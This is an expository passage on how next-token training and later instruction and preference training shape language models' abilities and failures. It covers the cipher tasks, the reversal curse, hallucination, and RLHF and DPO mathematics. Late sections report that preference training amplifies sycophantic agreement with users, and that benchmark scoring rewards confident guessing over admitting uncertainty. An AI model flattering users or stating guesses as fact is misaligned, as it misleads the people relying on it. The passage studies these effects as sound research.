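As the accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.11 to 0.60. At 0.5, the model would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 200-question test. Researchers would see no ability in small models and then a sharp rise in larger ones, although accuracy per token had improved steadily. The loss on the correct answer shows this steady improvement.

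When developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wanted to choose training data by experimenting with models of up to 1 billion parameters, but models of that size often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests. They therefore measured the loss on the correct answer, which still distinguished better data from worse.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some jumps remain even with a smoother score. Models that differ only in their training's random seed can fall into two groups, those that have learned a task and those that haven't. The average over many such models may then change gradually even though no single model does. The survey also describes reorganizations inside networks, where a new mechanism replaces an old one.

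The sharp rise also matters in practice, whatever causes it. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a user gains little from a model that gets 80% of the tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument undermines the claim that such abilities are unpredictable in principle. But the loss on a whole corpus would not be enough to predict them. One would have to measure the loss on answers to the specific task and know how strictly those answers are scored.

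### What the training text already contains

All these results come from models trained to predict the next token, but they don't show that ordinary human writing was enough to produce the abilities, because developers now add material resembling the later tasks to the base model's training data.

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, then on a further 100 billion tokens that included mathematics and programming problems, questions with answers, instructions with responses, and written-out reasoning. They included the instructions and the reasoning to prepare the model for further training. This second stage, which developers call mid-training, uses the same next-token loss as the first, and they call the result a base model.

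Other developers do much the same. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second training stage of about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 added "agentic data" in mid-training to improve the model's programming. They also added a second loss for predicting one token further ahead, so "next-token prediction" only approximately describes this model's objective.

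*How2Everything* (2026) shows how much the late stage can matter. Its benchmark tests whether models can write step-by-step instructions for everyday and specialist procedures. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 10.4 at the end of its first training stage. Mid-training raised this to 22.3, and all later training raised it only to 27.4. The official base model already includes mid-training, so someone who compared it with the finished model would attribute 22.3 points to next-token prediction, even though more than half of them came from specially chosen data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports that the late data significantly improved many of the model's scores. But that data included higher-quality ordinary text as well, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the instruction data.

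Some of this material enters the training data unintentionally, because web crawlers collect the large amount of chatbot-written text now online. A base model trained on recent web text may therefore answer a bare question as a chatbot would. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers filtered out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, but only because such text adds little information and may do harm in long training runs.

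To explain why a base model can do something, we need to know what was in its training text as well as what the loss was. The loss measures how well the model predicts that text, whatever it contains. If the text contains millions of solved problems, then solving problems lowers the loss.

### Models trained only on old text

Training a model on text written before computers existed is one way to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of modern data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation on recent web pages.

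On average the old-text model did worse than its twin, although it did about as well on language understanding and numeracy. It was furthest behind on knowledge. About half of that gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect much of the rest comes from the subjects people wrote about and from errors in scanned text. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

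The most informative test used Python, a programming language that dates from the 1990s. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text a few Python functions as examples, then asked them to write new functions to solve problems from HumanEval, with 100 attempts at each. They solved far fewer problems than models trained on web text, but they did solve some, and larger models solved more. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

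In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It did this correctly by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the change is a single character, and a model that copies functions with small variations might make the right change by luck in many attempts. The result is better evidence about Brown and colleagues' question of whether a model can learn from its prompt or only recognize what it already knows. This model can hardly have recognized Python, so it must have learned at least the form of a working program from the examples in its prompt.

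That conclusion depends on how well later text was kept out of the training data. An earlier version of the model could name the laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and the 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War. Later text can get in through modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library records. If facts about the 1940s got in, a little computer code might have too.

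Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial notes from their corpus, then trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on it. To check whether later text had leaked in, they measured how well models predicted descriptions of historical events. Models trained on old text did worse on events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's performance varied comparatively little across the centuries.

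Their model scored 43.3% on an easy set of school science questions, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2's largest version and 77.4% for a modern Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters. On a harder set it scored 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The old corpus contained 54 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what Qwen3 was trained on, and it lacked much of twentieth-century science, so these low scores don't show that modern base models owe their abilities to instructions and synthetic reasoning.

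GPT-3 could do new tasks from a handful of examples. Its training text can't have included transcripts of modern assistants, because Brown and colleagues published their results in May 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The text did include ordinary web pages with questions and answers, and even some of the test questions. Brown and colleagues searched for this overlap with the tests and found that it had little effect on most scores.

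## Which failures does the training objective explain?

GPT-3's successes are a weak test of explanations based on the training objective, because many accounts of how language models work would lead us to expect good results on tasks that are common in the training text. A better test is to work out from the objective where models should fail, then check whether they do.

### Mistakes predicted in advance

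In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what problem training had shaped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve, and used the answer to predict the models' strengths and weaknesses. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) Their "teleological approach" amounts to taking the design stance towards the whole model. Biologists reason in the same way when they expect a bird that stores thousands of seeds to have a better spatial memory than a related bird that stores few.

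McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that mostly have one right answer, which can be found by a simple procedure. For example, reversing a list of words takes the same steps whatever the words are. They predicted that language models would nonetheless do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and when the task is common on the web. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. These predictions were risky, since nothing in the tasks gives a reason to expect probability to make a difference.

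### Why uncertainty favours likely answers

The argument uses Bayes' rule. The best answer to a prompt is the output with the highest probability given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input. The second measures how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the input.

One task was to decode a message in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. Suppose the decoded message ends with "a bridge of their owl". Someone who applies the cipher perfectly knows that only "owl" fits the encoded letters. The first factor is therefore zero for every other word, so it doesn't matter how unlikely "owl" is in this sentence.

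But a trained network's estimate of the fit is rarely perfect. Suppose it gives the encoded letters a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.05 if it is "own". Suppose also that, leaving the encoded letters aside, the sentence has a probability of 0.001 of ending in "owl" and 0.5 of ending in "own". The products are 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for "owl" and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for "own". After dividing by their total, "owl" has a probability of only about 3%, although it fits the letters 18 times better. GPT-4 answered "own" when McCoy and colleagues gave it this sentence.

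In this example, the model would choose "owl" only if its estimate for "own" fell below 0.0018. A more accurate understanding of the cipher therefore reduces the model's bias toward likely answers, but the less likely the right answer is, the more accurate the model has to be. If the message ends in "own", the same uncertainty about the cipher does no harm.

Rare tasks should also be harder, because a model that has seen few examples of a task will have a poor estimate of how well each answer fits. McCoy and colleagues use the two factors to describe the problem that the model has to solve, and do not claim that GPT-4 calculates them separately.

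### What GPT-4 got wrong

The results largely matched the predictions. The first four rows of the table keep the task the same and vary whether the right answer is an ordinary sentence or a scrambled string of words. The other four compare two versions of a task, one of which is more common on the web. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to its end and adds "ay". Its variants differ in what they add to words that start with a vowel.

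| Task | Easier version | GPT-4 | Harder version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place cipher | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Scrambled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Scrambled words | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Scrambled words | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Scrambled words | 2% |
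| Translate English into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Join one letter from each word in a list | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Similar formula with no special use | 0% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The probability of the input had a smaller effect, as predicted. When GPT-4 had to encode a message in the 13-place cipher, it succeeded 21% of the time with ordinary sentences and 11% with unlikely ones.

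Differences in difficulty don't easily explain the cipher results. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one place and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. The three most common shifts in a large sample of web text are 1, 3 and 13, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. Its errors also fit the Bayesian argument. With a shift of ten, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, when the message was about a university professor. If a model can get almost no information from the input, its answer depends almost entirely on how probable the text is in itself, and famous quotations are very probable.

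Sorting provided a control. In the same web sample, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order for numbers come up about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not hard for it in general.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They mostly used simple prompts and expected step-by-step reasoning to raise the scores. GPT-4 is not a base model, but they set its further training aside because the next-token stage is much longer and, they conjectured, shapes a model more. The experiment alone can't confirm this because it didn't compare GPT-4 with its base model.

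*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All of them were sensitive to the probability of the answer on at least some tasks. Claude 3 could decode some of the rare shifts, so it seems to have learned a more general method, but it was still most accurate on a shift of 13.

This version also concedes that the effects may not be specific to next-token prediction. Any system that models text would probably favour likely word sequences, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. People also find it easier to repeat a sentence than a scrambled list of the same words. So the results support an explanation based on statistical training on text, but they don't show that predicting text differently, for example by filling in missing words,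 would have avoided the problem.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an obvious next test because next-token prediction was no longer the only major influence on how the model solved problems. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a subset of the original tasks.

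o1-preview was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. On the 13-place cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. But most of the differences between common and rare tasks disappeared. It correctly formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

Differences can be hard to see when scores are this close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1-preview sort words that all began with "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also compared a common cipher, which shifts letters by 13 places, with a rare one that shifts them by 12. The model did equally well on both when the answer was a likely sentence, but better on the common cipher when the answer was unlikely. It also wrote much longer hidden reasoning for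 the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms, even where its accuracy was the same.

This is roughly what we would expect from the numerical example. Careful reasoning improves the model's estimate of how well an answer fits, which is enough to overcome a moderate preference for likely text but not always a strong one. McCoy and colleagues also mention the possibility that the model considers several lines of reasoning and favours those that end in a plausible answer.

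In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o, a chat model without this kind of training, on similar ciphers in December 2024. With real words, it decoded every message at a shift of three, 80% at six and 68% at nine, but with nonsense words it decoded only 28%, 40% and 32%. They attribute the advantage of real words to memorized pairs of words and their encoded forms. That is plausible for a shift of three, which is common on the web. There must be far fewer such pairs to memorize at nine, so a preference for likely answers seems the better explanation there. Nonsense words may also be harder because they split into unusual tokens.

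Musawi and Lu also had GPT-4o write out a table showing which letter stands for which before answering. The tables were correct every time, but the model got only 2% of the answers right at a shift of nine. Being able to write out the rule was evidently not enough for this model to apply it to a whole message.

### Rare tasks in 2026

These direct tests of unlikely answers all date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of 2026 may make too few mistakes on the original tasks for the effect to show. More recent evidence comes from different experiments and mostly concerns rare tasks.

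In their original studies, McCoy and colleagues could only estimate how often each task occurs on the web, and common tasks might differ from rare ones in other ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled frequency directly by inserting artificial tasks into the pretraining data of OLMo models at chosen rates. Only the larger models learned the low-frequency tasks. This is good evidence that frequency itself matters during next-token training. It also suggests that as models grow, the tasks they fail to learn will be increasingly rare.

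Language models can still do far worse on programming problems when the programming language is unfamiliar. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. In five "esoteric" languages, which people mostly invent for fun, no model solved more than about 11% in any language, even with full documentation in the prompt. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python and about 2,000 labelled as Brainfuck, the most common of the five.

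But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because these languages are difficult by design. A Brainfuck program uses only eight different symbols to move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up study, gives another reason for doubt. It tested six models as coding agents that could run and correct their programs. Every agent did at least as well in Whitespace as in Brainfuck, even though GitHub has far fewer projects in Whitespace (125). Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck.

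The strongest agents largely overcame the difficulty. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 2 when it had to answer in one attempt without running any code. It usually did so by writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, in effect replacing a rare task with a common one. When Sharma and colleagues didn't allow this, it solved only 29. McCoy and colleagues had similarly suggested giving o1 a component that runs Python code and involves no probabilistic judgment.

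### The one hard choice in a path

The failures so far come from what a model learns about likely text. Teacher forcing can cause a different kind of failure, because the model always sees the correct earlier tokens during training. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a simple path-finding task.

The task uses a star-shaped graph in which several arms extend from one starting point. Here is a small example with three arms:

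- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 3 → 6 → 0

The prompt lists the nine links in random order, then gives the start, 7, and a goal, such as 8. The model has to write the path: 7, 5, 1, 8.

Only the first step requires a choice. Three links leave 7, and to find the right one the model has to trace the path back from the goal, 8. The link into 8 comes from 1, and the link into 1 comes from 5, so the first step is to 5. After that step, the model only has to find the link that leaves 5 and then the link that leaves 1.

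During training, the model receives the correct first step before it predicts the second. It can therefore learn the easy rule, "find the link that leaves the current point", and get every later token right. If it guesses the first step at random, its loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, on that step and zero on the rest of the path. When it later writes paths by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it reaches the goal one time in three. But if it is given the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, as in training, it gets more than 93% of the tokens right on average on a path with ten steps after the start.

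The easy rule also removes the training signal that could have taught the model to make the hard choice. If the model had to predict 1 without seeing 5, it would have to find the link that ends at 8, which is the first step of the backward trace. It could then extend the trace by another link to find 5. With 5 already in view, the model can predict 1 without learning that first step, so it has to learn the whole trace at once from its errors on a single token. Xu and colleagues met the same difficulty when they gave models no credit for the intermediate steps.

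In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, transformers trained in the usual way did no better than guessing the arm, even on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. Mamba models also did no better than guessing, so the failure isn't specific to transformers. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this shortcut the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner (cited in the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025).

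A perfect predictor would choose the right arm, because that removes the remaining 1.58 bits of loss, so the objective does not favour this failure. But gradient descent doesn't reach that predictor when the model is given the correct earlier tokens. The order of the data also matters. When Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the objective and the graphs the same but had models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, each step required only one lookup and the models learned the task.

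People sometimes confuse this with another objection to next-token prediction, that small errors accumulate as a model generates text. If a model made an irreparable mistake on one token in a thousand, independently each time, only 37% of its thousand-token answers would be free of such mistakes. That argument concerns how a model uses what it has learned, and it fails when the model can detect and correct its mistakes. In the path task, the model never learns the right first step, so more careful generation would not help.

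### Predicting several tokens at once

If seeing the correct earlier tokens causes the problem, hiding them should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer's tokens with dummy tokens during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone and could no longer use the easy rule for the later steps. In some settings, models trained this way learned the task where ordinary training had failed. The improvement wasn't consistent, and they presented it as preliminary evidence.

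This is a form of multi-token prediction. In the version that Wyatt and colleagues describe, one network processes the context, and several output layers then each predict a different future token from the result, *h*:

P(next *k* tokens | context) = P(x₁ | *h*) × P(x₂ | *h*) × … × P(xₖ | *h*)

Unlike the chain rule, this formula treats the tokens as independent once the context is known. Suppose "She flew to" is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles". The first output layer gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Drawing both tokens from these layers would produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Developers can avoid this by using the extra predictions only in training, or by checking them against ordinary next-token predictions. The second loss in DeepSeek-V4's training is an objective of this kind.

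Wyatt and colleagues describe four other families. Some systems write a plan first and then the text. Some do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of tokens. Others, including diffusion models, start with a rough or masked version of the whole text and refine all of it over several rounds. The last family replaces the transformer with another architecture. That does not by itself change the objective, and Mamba, which is not a transformer but was trained on next-token prediction, also failed the path task.

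The survey attributes a wide range of problems to next-token prediction, including invented facts and long texts that become incoherent. For most of these, it shows that models trained this way have the problem, but not that the objective causes it. Showing the cause would require comparing models trained with different objectives but in otherwise similar ways, as in the path-finding experiments.

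### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to complete "B is" with A, a failure they named the reversal curse. They continued next-token training of GPT-3 and Llama base models on invented facts of the form "[name] is the composer of [work]". The models could then complete such sentences, but when the prompt described the work and asked for its composer, they almost never gave the right name. The correct name was no more probable than a random one.

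GPT-4, which had been through further training, showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it couldn't name her son.

The objective explains much of this failure. When the training text says "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss on her name strengthens whatever computation leads from "Tom Cruise" to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". It doesn't strengthen a computation in the other direction, because the model never has to predict "Tom Cruise" after his mother's name. A person who learns the fact can usually use it in either direction.

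The failure also depends on the data. If the training text states a fact in both orders, the model can learn both, and for well-known facts it often does. Models can also answer the reverse question when the original statement is in the prompt, because attention can then look up either name, so the failure concerns how training stores facts in the weights rather than a lack of logic.

If the left-to-right order causes the failure, a model trained without it should fail less often. LLaDA, a diffusion language model from 2025, learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. After instruction tuning, it could supply the previous line of a Chinese poem almost as often as the next one. GPT-4o was much better than LLaDA at the next line, but worse at the previous one. LLaDA's smaller gap fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in size, data and further training, so the comparison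 doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

### Why a good predictor makes up facts

Language models sometimes state invented facts as fluently as true ones, which people call hallucination. Errors in the training text account for some of this. But Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts its training text well would hallucinate even if every statement in that text were true.

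The argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from anything else. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 200 of them appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be ones the model has never seen.

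A good predictor of this source must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to unseen birthday statements. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, because every date is equally plausible. For each new person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If the model generates birthday statements freely, nearly 20% will be false.

A model could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays it has seen, or by writing "I don't know". However, the people who wrote the training text usually knew the birthdays they mentioned, so such a model would have a higher loss on that text. The argument assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that events it gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. Next-token training pushes models towards calibration, because correcting a systematic overestimate or underestimate lowers the loss.

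Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error. They considered using a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid by the probability it assigns them. Apart from some correction terms, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its rate of misclassifying statements. It may misclassify them because the facts are arbitrary, because its architecture is poorly suited to the problem, or because the right answer is too hard to compute. So the training objective explains why a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will generate false ones, but it may not explain why the model can't distinguish them.

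This account applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still hallucinate after further training because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If the penalty is three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

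Results that OpenAI published alongside the 2025 paper show how much a model's error rate can depend on how often it guesses. On the SimpleQA test, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, which is about a third as many errors, and declined 52%. Next-token training may make invented facts unavoidable in a calibrated base model, but it doesn't determine how often a finished assistant states them.

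Declining to answer works only if the model has some signal of when it is likely to be wrong, and its own probabilities provide a limited one. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied base and further-trained models from the Qwen and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks. They measured the probability of an answer given its question, whereas McCoy and colleagues varied how likely the answer was as text in general.

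Across different questions in the same benchmark, answers with a higher probability were usually correct more often, especially in mathematics. The exceptions were mostly base models, particularly on a test of following formatting instructions. But among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not reliably better, and methods that search for more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy. A model's probabilities may therefore be useful for identifying questions it should skip, but they are a poor guide for choosing among its answers to the same question.

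### Data, architecture and tokens

Researchers also use next-token prediction to explain failures in a much looser way. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, reports that some studies blame the training objective when models struggle to drop a learned pattern after the context changes, on the grounds that the objective favours completing patterns over deliberate reasoning. This may be right, but we can't use it to predict which tasks a model will fail, because almost any mistake could count as completing the wrong pattern. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is more useful because it specifies which of two similar tasks should be harder, and the results could have contradicted it.

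For other failures, the survey identifies more specific causes. Models share many human biases, such as a tendency to favour information that agrees with what they have already read. One source is the training text, which contains the same biases. The objective contributes, because a perfect next-token predictor would reproduce them, but the same objective applied to text without these biases would not produce them. Training on human preferences can then amplify the biases of the people who give the ratings.

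Architecture can produce similar effects by itself. Models often give different answers when the same information comes in a different order. Song and colleagues cite research that traces part of this to causal masking, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. Masking makes the model favor some positions over others, regardless of the data.

Tokens are a separate source of failures, and the best-known example is a model miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than as letters, so it has to learn the spelling separately. McCoy and colleagues tested whether tokens could explain the failures on their cipher and acronym tasks by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words. Both models spelled more than 99% of them correctly. Not knowing how words are spelled therefore can't explain those failures, though a model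 that can spell a word may still make mistakes when manipulating its letters.

Counting shows that several causes can affect one ability. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted the words in a list more accurately when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, which fits an explanation based on the training objective. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a different pattern in newer models. One representative frontier model counted correctly at almost every length up to 317 items, then began to fail within a narrow range of lengths. That looks more like a capacity limit than a preference for common numbers.

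The limit also depended on how the list was written. Another frontier model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The section sign is a much rarer separator, and it may also change how the text divides into tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the training data or the tokens caused the difference.

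## What does training on instructions and preferences change?

GPT-4 made the mistakes that McCoy and colleagues predicted from next-token training, even though it had been through further training. The two usual methods of further training are training on example answers and training on preferences. The first keeps the next-token loss but changes the text the model learns to predict, while the second changes the objective.

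### Training on example answers

In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, developers join each prompt and its example response into one text, with markers that show who is speaking and where the response ends. They usually compute the loss only on the response tokens, because a user will supply the prompt.

Fine-tuning on example dialogues uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theory of optimal prediction still applies, but to a different source of text. A base model may follow a question with more questions, but in the fine-tuning data a question is always followed by an answer and a marker that ends it. The model learns to continue a dialogue as one character, the assistant, and its probabilities estimate how the people or programs that produced the examples would have continued it.

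A lower loss on the examples doesn't necessarily mean better answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that perplexity did not correlate with the quality of their model's responses, so they chose the best version of the model by hand.

### Training on preferences

Preference training usually starts with the fine-tuned model. Developers use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

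P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

If the score were all that counted, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring response every time. *SuperHF* (2023) describes this as a collapse of the model's distribution. The reward model is also only an approximation of what people want, and it becomes less reliable for responses unlike those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

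objective = average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL is the divergence introduced in the theory of prediction, now with natural logarithms. The average is over responses that the model writes, whereas in next-token training it is over texts from the corpus.

The formula for the best possible model is simple:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

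The probability of response *y* to prompt *x* is its starting probability, reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, we can solve the formula for *r* and put the result into the objective, which becomes

objective = β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*)

Training can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

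Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a curt one with a starting probability of 0.9 and a friendly one with 0.1. The reward model scores them 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The curt response has a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the friendly one has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 0.74. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

A model that always gave the friendly response would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15, leaving a total of −0.15. The starting model scores 0.1, and the optimum scores about 0.25. Lowering β weakens the penalty and raises the optimal probability of the friendly response to about 0.86 at β = 0.25 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1.

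After preference training, a model's output probabilities are no longer estimates of how text continues. In this example, the friendly response came up about 10% of the time in the starting model's training text (if that model was accurate), and people prefer it 73% of the time, according to the reward model. The new probability, 0.45, is a compromise between the two that depends on β, so it doesn't estimate how often anything happens.

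The formula also accounts for side effects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, at the optimum, the average of any trait of the responses changes by

Cov(trait, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

where Cov is the covariance among the starting model's responses. If responses that agree with the user tend to get higher scores, training will make the model agree more often, even if no labeller meant to reward agreement.

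*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, introduced a way to do without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the optimum formula also works in reverse, so we can recover a reward from a model's probabilities. Z(x) cancels out when we compare two responses to the same prompt, which leaves

r_A − r_B = β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

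In the example, the friendly response became 4.5 times as probable and the curt one 0.61 times as probable, which gives a difference of 1, as it should. DPO puts this difference into the formula for preferences and trains the language model directly to predict which response people preferred. The loss is a cross-entropy, as in next-token training, but the model predicts a labeller's choice instead of the next token.

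Real training only approximates the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms optimize substitutes for this objective, and some developers drop the penalty.

### Better answers, worse predictions

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early demonstration of how much these methods can change a model's responses. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models on preferences and described the results in a 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The InstructGPT models also followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably.

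In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on human preferences became worse than their base models at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. They also found that such a model tends to repeat certain phrases across its different responses to the same prompt. They suggest that these phrases act as a scaffold for writing long, coherent answers, and that relying on them makes the model worse at predicting documents that don't contain them.

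### Confidence and accuracy

Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the usual source for the finding that further training undoes some of this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the claim that instruction tuning and preference training hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

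In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect in six newer models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They grouped each model's answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap between the two. For example, a model that was always 90% confident and right 70% of the time would have an error of 20 percentage points.

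| Model | Base model | Further-trained, plain prompt | Further-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 22 | 25 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same comparison. Most of the extra error appeared even with a plain prompt, so the chat format contributes but isn't the main cause. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted the further-trained models for confidence scores on a given answer, the scores were higher if the answer appeared as the model's own than if the user had supplied it. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked.

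These models had gone through several kinds of further training, so the comparison can't show which one made their calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to suspect the change of objective. An overconfident model could lower its next-token loss by making its most probable answers a little less probable, so if that correction is easy to learn, next-token training should already have made it. The same argument applies to training on example answers, which uses the same loss, but not to preference training, where lowering excessive confidence may not improve the objective.

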